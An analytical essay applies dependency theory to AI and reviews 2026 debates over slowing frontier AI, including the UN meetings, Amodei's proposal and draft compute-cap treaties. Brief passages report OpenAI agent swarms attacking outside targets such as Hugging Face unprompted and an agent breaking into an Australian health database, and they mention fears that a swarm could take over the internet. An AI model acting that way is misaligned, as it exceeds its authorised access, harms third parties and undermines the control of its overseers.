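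Neither man opposed trade. Three decades after his 1950 paper, Singer wrote that he had never doubted that both sides gained, and had asked only who gained more. He had also come to think that simple manufactures lose value against advanced ones, because the largest profits go to whoever leads in technology. This later argument applies more readily to AI than his original one.

The evidence on prices is mixed, and falling terms of trade are a real problem for some exporters in some periods but not a general rule. Singer cited a fall of 32% between 1957 and February 1982 for thirty commodities other than oil, but comparing the averages for 1957–60 and 1978–81 gives a fall of only 14%. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (Harvey, Kellard and colleagues) examined 25 commodities over four centuries and found a significant downward trend in eleven, in some cases for only part of the period. *Terms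 of Trade and North-South Relations* (Keller, 2026) found that the price of mining exports rose by 500% from 1962 to 2025 while world prices rose by 700%, a relative fall of a quarter.

### Frank, Cardoso and Faletto

In *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966), the economist Andre Gunder Frank made the much stronger claim that poor countries could now develop only by escaping most of their ties to a richer centre, which he called the metropolis. He wrote that today's rich countries "were never underdeveloped, though they may have been undeveloped". An undeveloped country has not industrialised yet, while an underdeveloped one, in his sense, has become poor through its ties to the metropolis. He pointed to São Paulo, which built up Latin America's largest industrial base during two world wars and the Depression but, he thought, was losing its independence as foreign companies returned.

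Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, disagreed. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1972), he observed that companies such as Volkswagen and General Electric were making goods in the region to sell there, so they needed customers with money. Dependence and growth could therefore go together. But the technology still came from abroad, mainly from the United States, and he thought this kept the region dependent. Cardoso and Faletto (1979), in a work of the same title, added that a country can transform what it produces without gaining control over the main decisions. They also stressed that some local groups profit from dependence and help maintain it.

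If Frank was right, Kenya would lose by relying on American models, whereas on Cardoso's view Kenyan banks and hospitals may benefit greatly from them while people in California and Washington decide what the models can do and who may use them. Cardoso's view better fits the June 2026 cut-off, when Washington interrupted a service that Indian companies found useful.

### Three digital versions

Michael Kwet, who studied technology in South African schools, argues in *Digital colonialism* (2019) that American companies dominate other countries through their ownership and control of software, hardware and networks. In a later essay, Kwet reported that Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments. Pupils who grow up with its products may prefer them as adults and as programmers. Free software, which anyone may inspect and change, once let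 users escape this control. But a cloud service runs on the company's own computers, so users can't change it even if the code is free.

Kwet regards the United States as the only real digital empire. He notes that among the world's largest public companies, American firms earned 76% of the profits in software and computer services, and Chinese firms 10%. His case remains strong for chips but looks weaker for software now that Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, which a school or ministry can run on its own machines.

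Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias are more concerned with what companies take. Their *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) argues that phones, workplaces and online platforms turn human life into data from which companies profit. They mean "colonialism" literally. Colonisers seized land and labour that later fed industrial capitalism, and they think data is now feeding a new stage of capitalism. Their theory is not mainly about North and South, since the companies they list include Alibaba and Baidu as well as Amazon and Facebook, and the people whose data is taken live in London and Beijing as well as Nairobi. Research ICT Africa's *Colonising ourselves?* (2020) also reports that Couldry wanted critics to pay more attention to China.

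The comparison with land is also flawed, because a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, while a company that copies data about Kenyan patients leaves the original records in Kenya. Kenya usually lacks the computing power and staff to use those records, which returns the argument to Kwet's concern with ownership.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, ask whose values shape the technology. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, now part of Google, so the critique came partly from inside a leading AI company. They use the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. One of their examples is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment. Less was spent on Black patients with the same needs, so the algorithm selected them less often. It may have predicted costs well, but its designers had chosen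 the wrong thing to predict.

"Decolonial AI" (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) recommends that AI researchers examine their assumptions as part of their technical work, that powerful institutions learn from people at the margins, and that affected communities organise to contest AI systems. It also warns against dividing the world too neatly into North and South or powerful and oppressed.

### Who earned what in Nairobi

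In January 2023 *Time* magazine published an investigation into how OpenAI had made ChatGPT less likely to produce abusive text. The company had hired Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Nairobi, to label passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. *Time* reported that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama said they could earn up to $3.74, or 30%, and that the fee also had to cover offices, benefits and supervisors. The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours. Some labellers said the material had left them distressed. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, and many labellers lost their jobs or moved to projects that paid less.

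Kwet reports that a content moderator in India could earn as little as $3,500 a year, up from $1,400, while elite programmers at large technology companies earned $250,000 or more.

These very large gaps don't by themselves show that trade with OpenAI made Kenya poorer. Wages differ between countries for many reasons, and the labellers may have had worse alternatives. Prebisch's claim was about a trend, so the test is whether an hour of labelling buys less over time. A ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in early 2023, or ten to fifteen hours of a labeller's take-home pay. Anyone can now download models that far outscore GPT-4, the best model of that year. The labellers' terms of trade have probably improved, measured by how much AI an hour's work will buy.

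Singer's later argument holds up better, because the profits and expertise stayed with the company that led in technology. The labellers also had little bargaining power, since OpenAI could hire people in other countries, and models can now do some of the labelling. Frank feared in 1966 that synthetic coffee would destroy São Paulo's coffee economy. It did not, but automation is a more credible threat to data workers than synthetic coffee was to São Paulo.

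### Whose harms count as safety

The Nairobi labellers were doing safety work, since their filter protected users from material that the labellers had to read all day. Yet the rules for frontier AI in California, New York and Europe deal with harms such as catastrophic misuse of a model, and none of the thresholds described earlier depends on how a developer treats the people who prepared its data. Labour law could cover that treatment, but Kenyan labour law has limited reach over a buyer in San Francisco, and the governments that write frontier rules have chosen which of a model's harms to include.

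Mohamed and colleagues made a similar complaint about the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017. The principles covered autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI, but did not acknowledge that threats to peace and security affect conflict zones in developing countries first. Mohamed and colleagues called both subjects critical and wanted to add other harms to the list without removing these.

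Some who take up this critique also wrongly treat catastrophic risk as a worry only for rich countries. Kenyan banks use much of the same software as American ones and have fewer specialists to fix it, so an AI model that finds and exploits software flaws may do more damage in Kenya than in the United States.

### Who sits in the forums

The best-known figures on representation come from a UN advisory body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity. For the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it took seven recent international initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, and counted how many each of the 193 member states had joined. Slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, give the full distribution:

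| Initiatives joined | Countries |
|---|---|
| All 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| None | 118 |

The seven countries at the top are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States). No other country could have scored seven, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The 118 absent countries are more informative. Most were in the Global South, according to the United Nations, and nine were among the sixty leading countries in AI, so the lack of an AI industry can't fully explain their absence. The method slightly understates participation because it ignored countries that took part only through the European Union or the African Union.

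Participation has widened since. In September 2025 the UN held a meeting on AI governance that UN Geneva (2025) described as the first to give all 193 members a say. Then 88 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Only 75 had joined anything in the 2024 count, so roughly a dozen of the absent countries, and perhaps many more, must have signed something by now.

But the declaration is voluntary. Binding rules, such as Europe's AI Act and the American chip regulations, come from legislatures and agencies in which developing countries have no vote. Because these countries have so far gained places mainly in forums that cannot compel anyone, a new count of signatures would overstate their progress.

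Rules can also spread without any forum. Couldry and Mejias note that Brazil and other countries modeled their data protection laws on Europe's GDPR. They credit the GDPR with challenging the idea that companies may collect whatever data they like. But the law relies on individual consent, which means little when a company can combine data from many sources to infer things that nobody agreed to reveal. They fear that such regulation will allow companies to keep taking data by making the practice tolerable.

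The same could happen with frontier AI. If a foreign model passes an official safety test, a ministry may feel comfortable building its services around the model and become more dependent as a result. Still, Brazil's legislature chose to follow the European example rather than having it imposed, and Brazilians gained legal rights as a result.

### Countries that climbed

The success of South Korea and Taiwan is hard to reconcile with Frank's theory. Both were poor in 1960 and grew rich while trading heavily with the United States and Japan. Taiwan's leading chipmaker, TSMC, began in 1987 as a joint venture between the government, private Taiwanese investors and the Dutch company Philips. Cardoso had described this mixture of state, local and foreign capital as the new form of dependence. Yet TSMC mastered the technology, and American AI companies now depend on TSMC to make their chips.

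Defenders of the theory can answer that South Korea and Taiwan were special cases, because Washington gave them aid and an open market during the Cold War and their governments were strong enough to set terms for foreign investors. This is a fair point, but it implies that a country's own policies can turn dependence into an advantage. Cardoso's version is also difficult to test, because it allows for both stagnation and growth. A better test is whether a country learns to make technology that others need. Taiwan has passed it and China has largely done so in AI, but India has not yet.

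China also remained partly open. It blocked many American internet services, which helped companies such as Baidu and Alibaba grow, but its AI developers kept buying and renting American chips for as long as they could.

A second difficulty is more a problem for the ladder-pulling objection than for dependency theory. Much of the dependence described here arose in markets without any frontier AI rule. Sama's contracts came before such rules existed, and Microsoft entered South African schools by offering software and training. The big cloud companies offered weaker chips in Brazil and South Africa than in the United States before Washington proposed to limit sales to either country. Repealing every safety rule would not change any of this. If the dependency theorists are right, critics who concentrate on safety rules are blaming a minor cause, because such rules can add to a small laboratory's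 difficulties but did not create them.

The historian Quinn Slobodian thinks the language of empire has become a substitute for analysis. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, he points out that real empires ruled through local middlemen, known as compradors, who benefited from the arrangement. Users of digital services also get things they want, and many people in rich countries own shares in the companies through their pensions. A story with only colonisers and colonised leaves out these people, along with governments that act for themselves, as Brazil did when it enforced its laws against Elon Musk's social network, X.

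Local elites can also use the language of digital colonialism. Kwet worried that the South African education department's cloud might be used to monitor pupils. Moving their records from Microsoft to the state would increase South Africa's sovereignty in one sense, but the pupils might have no more control than before. The co-founder of Sarvam who warned of "technological colonisation" was selling an Indian alternative. Such people may still be right, but their proposals raise the questions of who would gain control and whether anyone could hold them to account.

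### What would reduce dependence

Someone who thinks rules are the whole problem will want to exempt late-developing countries from them. Dependency theorists would also try to change who owns the technology and who can bargain over its price.

Keller's simulations suggest how much bargaining power might be worth. If mining countries had raised their prices as the oil exporters' group OPEC did, sub-Saharan Africa would own net foreign assets worth 1,400% of its annual output, instead of owing 43%. The figure is far too optimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that buyers would have bought as much metal at the higher price. But by the same method, a price rise of only 40% would have taken the region out of net debt.

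Data workers are much easier to replace than oil, so a minimum wage in Kenya alone might send the work to another country. A better rule would apply where the models are sold. Europe, for example, could add decent pay and psychological support for data labellers to its existing duties for developers. The cost would be small. An extra $2 an hour on Sama's contracts would have cost about $32,000 and at least doubled the take-home pay that *Time* reported.

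Prebisch's advice on regional co-operation also applies to AI. He complained that neighbouring Latin American countries were building the same industries, each too small to be efficient. Latam-GPT, a shared regional model, avoids this mistake. Slobodian mentions data trusts and co-operatively owned platforms, which would give users a share in decisions and profits. Kwet's argument supports open models on public computers, and would be a reason to oppose limits on releasing such models.

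Cardoso's argument has the most awkward implication for a frontier AI regime. If countries are dependent because others produce the technology, cheap access to an American model would leave them dependent. To end their dependence, they would need the engineers, methods and chips to build such models themselves. That would increase the number of organisations able to build frontier models, which a government that considers them dangerous will want to reduce.

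## The 2026 United Nations debate on slowing frontier AI

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company asked the industry to slow down, and within two weeks governments were arguing about this at the United Nations. Several ministers from developing countries accepted that the danger was real, but they wanted to know who would set the pace and what their countries would get in return.

### Amodei's proposal

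*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, without stopping training altogether, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been speeding up the creation of new AI since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being told to, attacked outside targets including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

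His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some of this co-ordination is legally difficult.
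3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Defenders of frontier AI rules usually answer the ladder-pulling objection in the same way, by saying that the rules come when the danger does. This timing also means that Anthropic and its rivals had made most of their progress before their leaders asked anyone to slow down.

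Amodei said little to reassure countries further behind. He wrote that a co-ordinated slowdown would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. But if the leaders slow down, their lead shrinks unless the followers slow down too, either by agreement or because someone denies them chips and models. Amodei was probably thinking of China, but American chip rules aimed at China already affect Malaysia and Brazil.

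Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without working out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* Others distrusted Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is some evidence of good faith, since it applies to Anthropic first. But evaluators do not slow a company down, so Anthropic had not yet given up any of its lead.

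### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published their own appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to test models before deployment and let independent evaluators examine them, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. They want governments to co-ordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also propose that UN members explore a new international institution to set standards, help with verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

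The 22 signatories at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Both Finland's president and its prime minister signed.

| Region | Countries whose leaders signed at the launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
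| Central and South-East Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| North America | Canada |
| Oceania | Australia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |
| South Asia | None |

Four days later the number of countries had reached 26, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

Kenya and South Africa signed, so rich countries are not the only ones that want mandatory testing. But European countries made up more than half of the original signatories, and most developing countries were not among them.

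The signatories promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they asked only for scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. That would help a Kenyan ministry check a foreign model, but would not help it build one or make the foreign one cheaper. The signatories also left open how capable a model must be before its developer has to test it, and who pays, which could matter more to a small laboratory in Nairobi than the rest of the appeal.

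### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency that month and used it to call a meeting of ministers on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australians had borne a risk created by an American company, and defenders of frontier AI rules cite this kind of cross-border risk as the main reason frontier AI is not a purely national matter.

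Four outsiders spoke first. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman and Amodei both wanted common standards for testing models. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business is open-source AI, thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest. He recommended more open-source AI.

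Most of these proposals would exclude nobody. A ban on making biological weapons would not burden an honest developer, and reporting incidents would take little work. But *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing. A licence could keep a latecomer out altogether, depending on who issues it and what it costs.

The ministers disagreed about where to make the rules. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted governments to write them together within the UN. According to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Neither Pakistan nor Barbados belongs to the G20. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide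 on its own controls and that any talks must proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

The Security Council is a poor place to settle a complaint about unequal rules. Each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### Pakistan's argument

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, is often quoted for his warning about gatekeeping, but he also accepted part of the case for slowing down. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he wanted humans to stay in control of how AI systems are structured and to limit the speed and nature of their future capabilities. He also wanted to keep AI from becoming part of the arms race and called for measures to build confidence between rival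 armed forces.

He objected to slowing down in a way that let a few set the pace while restrictions held others back. He argued that this would widen existing divides and could turn a safety agenda into a strategy of technological exclusion. He also argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, decisions about those risks could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted open forums under the UN in which every state could take part.

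Dar's version of the ladder-pulling objection is careful because it is conditional. His complaint about exclusion would not apply if the leaders slowed down without restricting anyone else, nor would his complaint about legitimacy if all states agreed on a limit that covered them all.

Dar's principle also applies to Pakistan. If everyone bears the risk of a dangerous model, other countries have a claim to limit what a laboratory in Lahore trains, just as Pakistan has a claim to limit what one in San Francisco trains. Dar did not ask for an exemption in the reported speech. Pakistan has been less consistent about nuclear weapons, keeping its own while complaining of nuclear apartheid.

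The weakness of relying on universal forums is that they are slow. If Amodei is right that a catastrophic swarm could be possible within a year, 193 governments are unlikely to agree on a limit in time. Dar could answer that the leaders in AI need wider consent only to restrict others, not to restrain themselves. Anthropic, for example, could train its next model more slowly without Pakistan's approval.

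### Different complaints from different governments

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The requests that Jahangir and Hendrix collected from the debate differ a good deal.

| Country | Main request | What it would require of the leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | A chance for every state to shape the rules | Some of their control over the rules |
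| DR Congo | A fund to build capacity | Money |
| South Africa | An African stake in rule-making, and more processing of its minerals at home | Control, and some industry |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Technology and money |
| Nigeria | Freedom from rules based mainly on fear | Restraint in writing rules |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Acceptance of a common legal framework |

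Some of these requests conflict. President Erdoğan of Türkiye said that a common legal framework was long overdue. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia" and stressed what AI could do for health care, farming and schools. Giving every state a vote would satisfy Barbados, but the majority might then adopt a strict convention that Nigeria dislikes. Nigeria and South Africa, the two largest economies in sub-Saharan Africa, also differed in emphasis, since South Africa's president had signed the appeal for mandatory testing.

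Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also opposed regulating in advance, but because he distrusts governments in general. He offered companies tax incentives and limited liability when they work with AI agents. The offer might attract foreign AI companies to Argentina, though it would not by itself teach Argentines to build frontier models.

The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both mentioned their minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked the metal to AI infrastructure. This hints at the bargaining power that dependency theorists wanted for exporters of raw materials. Congo's power over AI companies is probably limited, because batteries use far more cobalt than computer chips do, so an embargo would hurt carmakers before companies like OpenAI.

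How much these countries stand to lose is very uncertain. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years under the right conditions. That is roughly 0.4% a year, a useful gain, but far less than the century of progress in a decade that the World Bank has described. If the lower estimate is right, delaying frontier AI by a year or two would reduce the region's output only slightly, and much of the gain may come from models that already exist.

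### Washington's refusal

The United States opposed both slowing AI and setting global rules for it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

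Nigeria and the United States both dislike policy that starts from risk, but critics of safety rules have reason to doubt that Washington is an ally. The American government has done more than any other to restrict access to chips, and for eighteen days in June it cut off foreigners from two finished models. It rejects rules that other countries would help to write while keeping those it sets on its own. Amodei's proposal at least included an agreement with other governments, though late in the plan.

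Kratsios offered other countries a share in the benefits. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had explained in June what this might involve. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he advised governments not to try to control every layer of AI technology within their own borders. He recommended "innovation sovereignty", which means being able to contribute to future breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies.

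Helberg's advice makes good economic sense, since few countries could build a whole AI industry and most would waste money trying. But he gave it on 25 June, during the American cut-off of Anthropic's newest models. A partner that had followed it would have had no comparable models of its own to use instead.

### China and its new organisation

China presented itself as the reasonable alternative. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to give development and safety equal weight, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Yet China had dismissed the American companies' appeal for slower development as a Cold War tactic. These positions are compatible if China objects to who proposed the slowdown and to any plan that preserves the American lead. They also suit China's interests, because developing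 countries have a majority in the General Assembly and many of them resent American chip controls.

The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. They made it without other countries, which was the arrangement Dar feared, but it is hard to see whom it harms, since Pakistan would also benefit if a warning between the two prevented a crisis.

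China has also been setting up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as the suggested headquarters. Pakistan is a founding member, and Dar praised WAICO in the Council as a concrete step towards AI "for good, and for all". In the same speech he asked for universal forums under the UN, although WAICO is a Chinese initiative and not a forum of that kind.

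WAICO is part of a broader Chinese offer. Chen (2026) reports in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, China courted the Global South with training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global rules. Some guests were receptive. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said governance should not begin with regulation, because countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities. He wanted to develop AI with several countries, including China.

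The obvious objection is that a country would exchange dependence on America for dependence on China. How far this is true depends on what China supplies:

- **Open-weight models** create the least dependence, because a ministry can keep any it has downloaded, though it may not get the next version.
- **Data centres** create more. If a Chinese company owns the building, supplies the chips and employs the engineers, it can raise its prices or leave.
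- **Training** could reduce dependence on everyone, including China, if it teaches people to build and adapt models. Courses in how to operate Chinese products would do the opposite.

China may also struggle to deliver the hardware, because its own developers are short of chips. A country that accepts Chinese chips might find American ones harder to get if the United States revives the condition against Chinese chips from its withdrawn 2025 plan.

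Still, a country is usually better off with two suppliers than one. Pakistan can ask Washington for better terms if it has a plausible offer from Beijing, and vice versa, but it loses this advantage if either demands exclusivity. WAICO cannot do much about a frontier slowdown, however, because the United States is very unlikely to join, and without it the organisation could not restrain American companies.

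### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the existing forum closest to what Dar requested. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to Stokel-Walker. Most of the 118 countries missing from the UN's 2024 count of AI initiatives must have sent delegations, though attending a conference is much easier than joining an agreement.

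Countries can voice their views in the Dialogue, but it gives them no power over frontier companies. It ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the September events were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. He also complained that AI companies had called on governments to act together but had not taken part meaningfully when the UN discussed AI. Members can next review the two bodies in 2027 or 2028, when they might allow the bodies to start work on norms.

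Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow frontier AI lies with a few companies and the governments that host them. In her view, the UN's job is to make sure the rest of the world isn't merely the track the others race on. This role is modest, but it would cover issues that a slowdown among five companies would not address, such as who can afford the resulting models.

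### What would the objectors accept?

None of the speeches described here contains an offer precise enough for another government to accept. Dar specified a procedure, a universal forum under the UN, but not a limit that Pakistan would support if the forum were created. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, came closest to stating terms when he asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, but he gave no quantities. Suminwa endorsed a fund to build capacity. Neither Rahman nor Suminwa promised to accept restrictions in exchange.

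The objecting governments had reasons to be vague about what they would accept. Nobody had shown them a draft treaty, and a government that states its terms early may get less than it could have and admits that its objection of principle is negotiable. But vagueness also has drawbacks, as the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty found with the treaty's vague promise of peaceful nuclear technology.

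A usable offer would be much more specific, so that everyone could later check whether each side had kept its word. South Africa could, for example, agree to mandatory testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if an international fund paid for the tests, South African evaluators took part and the American and Chinese companies submitted their models first. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal already includes the testing and a general wish to spread expertise, so two of its African signatories would be well placed to ask for the rest.

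Meanwhile, at a meeting in Paris on 9 November, the leading companies and some governments pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) begins with a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all". Others can see whether a company tests its models and shares warnings, but wide availability could mean anything from free models to a subscription sold in every country. Governments that want more than paid access have until the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to work out how much more they want.

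## Draft treaties that would cap AI development everywhere

Researchers have written several draft treaties, although the governments that objected to a slowdown at the United Nations were not considering one at the time. Two of these drafts would treat latecomers very differently. One would stop every country, including the United States and China, from training large models. The other would let frontier development continue but allow only approved countries to buy the chips needed for it. No government has adopted either.

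### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

The stricter text, from November 2025, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with three limits on training:

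- No new training run may exceed 10²⁴ operations.
- No further training of a finished model may exceed 10²³ operations. This covers every model that existed before the treaty.
- A run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only approved techniques.

The ban starts at a tenth of Europe's upper threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those laws only impose duties.

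Scher and colleagues would require anyone whose chips together exceed the power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a registered and monitored building. They chose 16 because that many H100s need about a week to complete 10²² operations and two years to complete 10²⁴. The rule would not affect hobbyists, and a small hidden cluster would be too slow for a banned run.

The treaty also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that research continued, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train today.

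Within these limits, people could keep using existing models, train small ones and do research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. The treaty's technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

### Chips for approved countries

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would set safety standards and check whether countries enforced them. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part, because their companies dominate the supply chain.

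A country that failed could improve its rules and try again. This is an advantage over the nuclear treaty's fixed cut-off date and India's one-off exemption. But a government might have to approve training runs in advance, audit data centres and arrange independent tests. Kenya would need specialists for this even if it had only one laboratory to supervise.

The paper expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. It concedes that critics may accuse the agreement of creating the same unfair divide as the nuclear treaty. Its main answer is that American export controls already exist, and that the agreement would give excluded countries a way to regain access. That answer is fair for China, but the United States does not now restrict chip sales to most developing countries, so for Kenya the agreement would be a new barrier. In return, the agency would have to share benefits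 such as training and computing infrastructure, but the paper gives no amounts.

The agreement becomes much more exclusive when combined with the US-led joint project that the same paper proposes. The United States would make the main decisions and consult its partners, all rich democracies. If the project eventually bought all the most advanced chips, a developing country could pass every test and still be unable to get the hardware for a frontier model.

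### A seven-month gap under different rules

Suppose one developer is seven months ahead of another, which is about the average American lead over China since 2023, and both improve at the same pace. If a treaty then forbids anyone to go beyond the leader's present level, the leader stops at once, while the follower keeps improving until it catches up seven months later.

Now suppose the treaty lets only licensed developers continue, and the leader holds the only licence. The follower has to stop where it is, and falls another month behind every month. After *t* months, the gap is:

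- under a universal cap at the leader's level: 7 − *t* months, until it reaches zero
- under an exclusive licence: 7 + *t* months, without limit

| Time since the treaty began | Gap under the universal cap | Gap under the exclusive licence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | None | 14 months |
| 2 years | None | 31 months |
| 5 years | None | 67 months |

The objection's third premise is that the limits close the route the leaders took. That is true of the exclusive licence but not of this universal cap. The Secure Chips Agreement would fall between the two if approved countries could buy all the chips they could afford. If it included an exclusive joint project, it would have the same effect as the licence.

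### What the leaders would keep

The example makes universal caps look fairer than they would be, because a follower can match the leader's model and still be behind. American companies have far more computing power than their rivals, so they could run many more copies of an equally good model. They would also keep their customers, who may have built software around the companies' models. If the leader had an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one, the true gap at the start would be ten months.

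Of the advantages that leading companies hold, research knowledge might last longest. The November draft forbids members to publish or teach prohibited research, so methods that a company had kept secret would probably have to stay secret.

The draft could preserve the leaders' advantage in hardware, which should otherwise erode because chips wear out within a few years. It lets the United States and China limit world chip production to replacements and modest growth. If they allocated new chips according to who was replacing old ones, the present distribution would persist. A country that wanted to make its own chips would need both of them to approve its purchase of chipmaking machines.

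The level of the cap matters more than any of this, because a follower can catch up only if the cap is at least as high as the compute used to train the leader's best model. The November draft sets it far lower. Training xAI's Grok 3, for example, took about 350 times as much compute as the draft would allow. Under the treaty, xAI could go on selling Grok 3, but nobody else could train a model on that scale. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already above the limit in mid-2025. The draft would permanently favour these models because they existed on a certain date, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favours states that had tested a bomb by 1967.

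Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 as precedents for limits below what the parties already had. Those treaties made the leading powers scrap dozens of warships and phase out thousands of warheads, but the November draft would not make any company retire a model.

This leniency is practical, because nobody can recall an open-weight model and few people would support a treaty that switched off ChatGPT. Latecomers could also keep the best open models, so Indian hospitals and Kenyan banks would lose little at first. The loss would fall on people who want to build models. How serious it is depends on how much building models matters, which is the objection's unsettled second premise.

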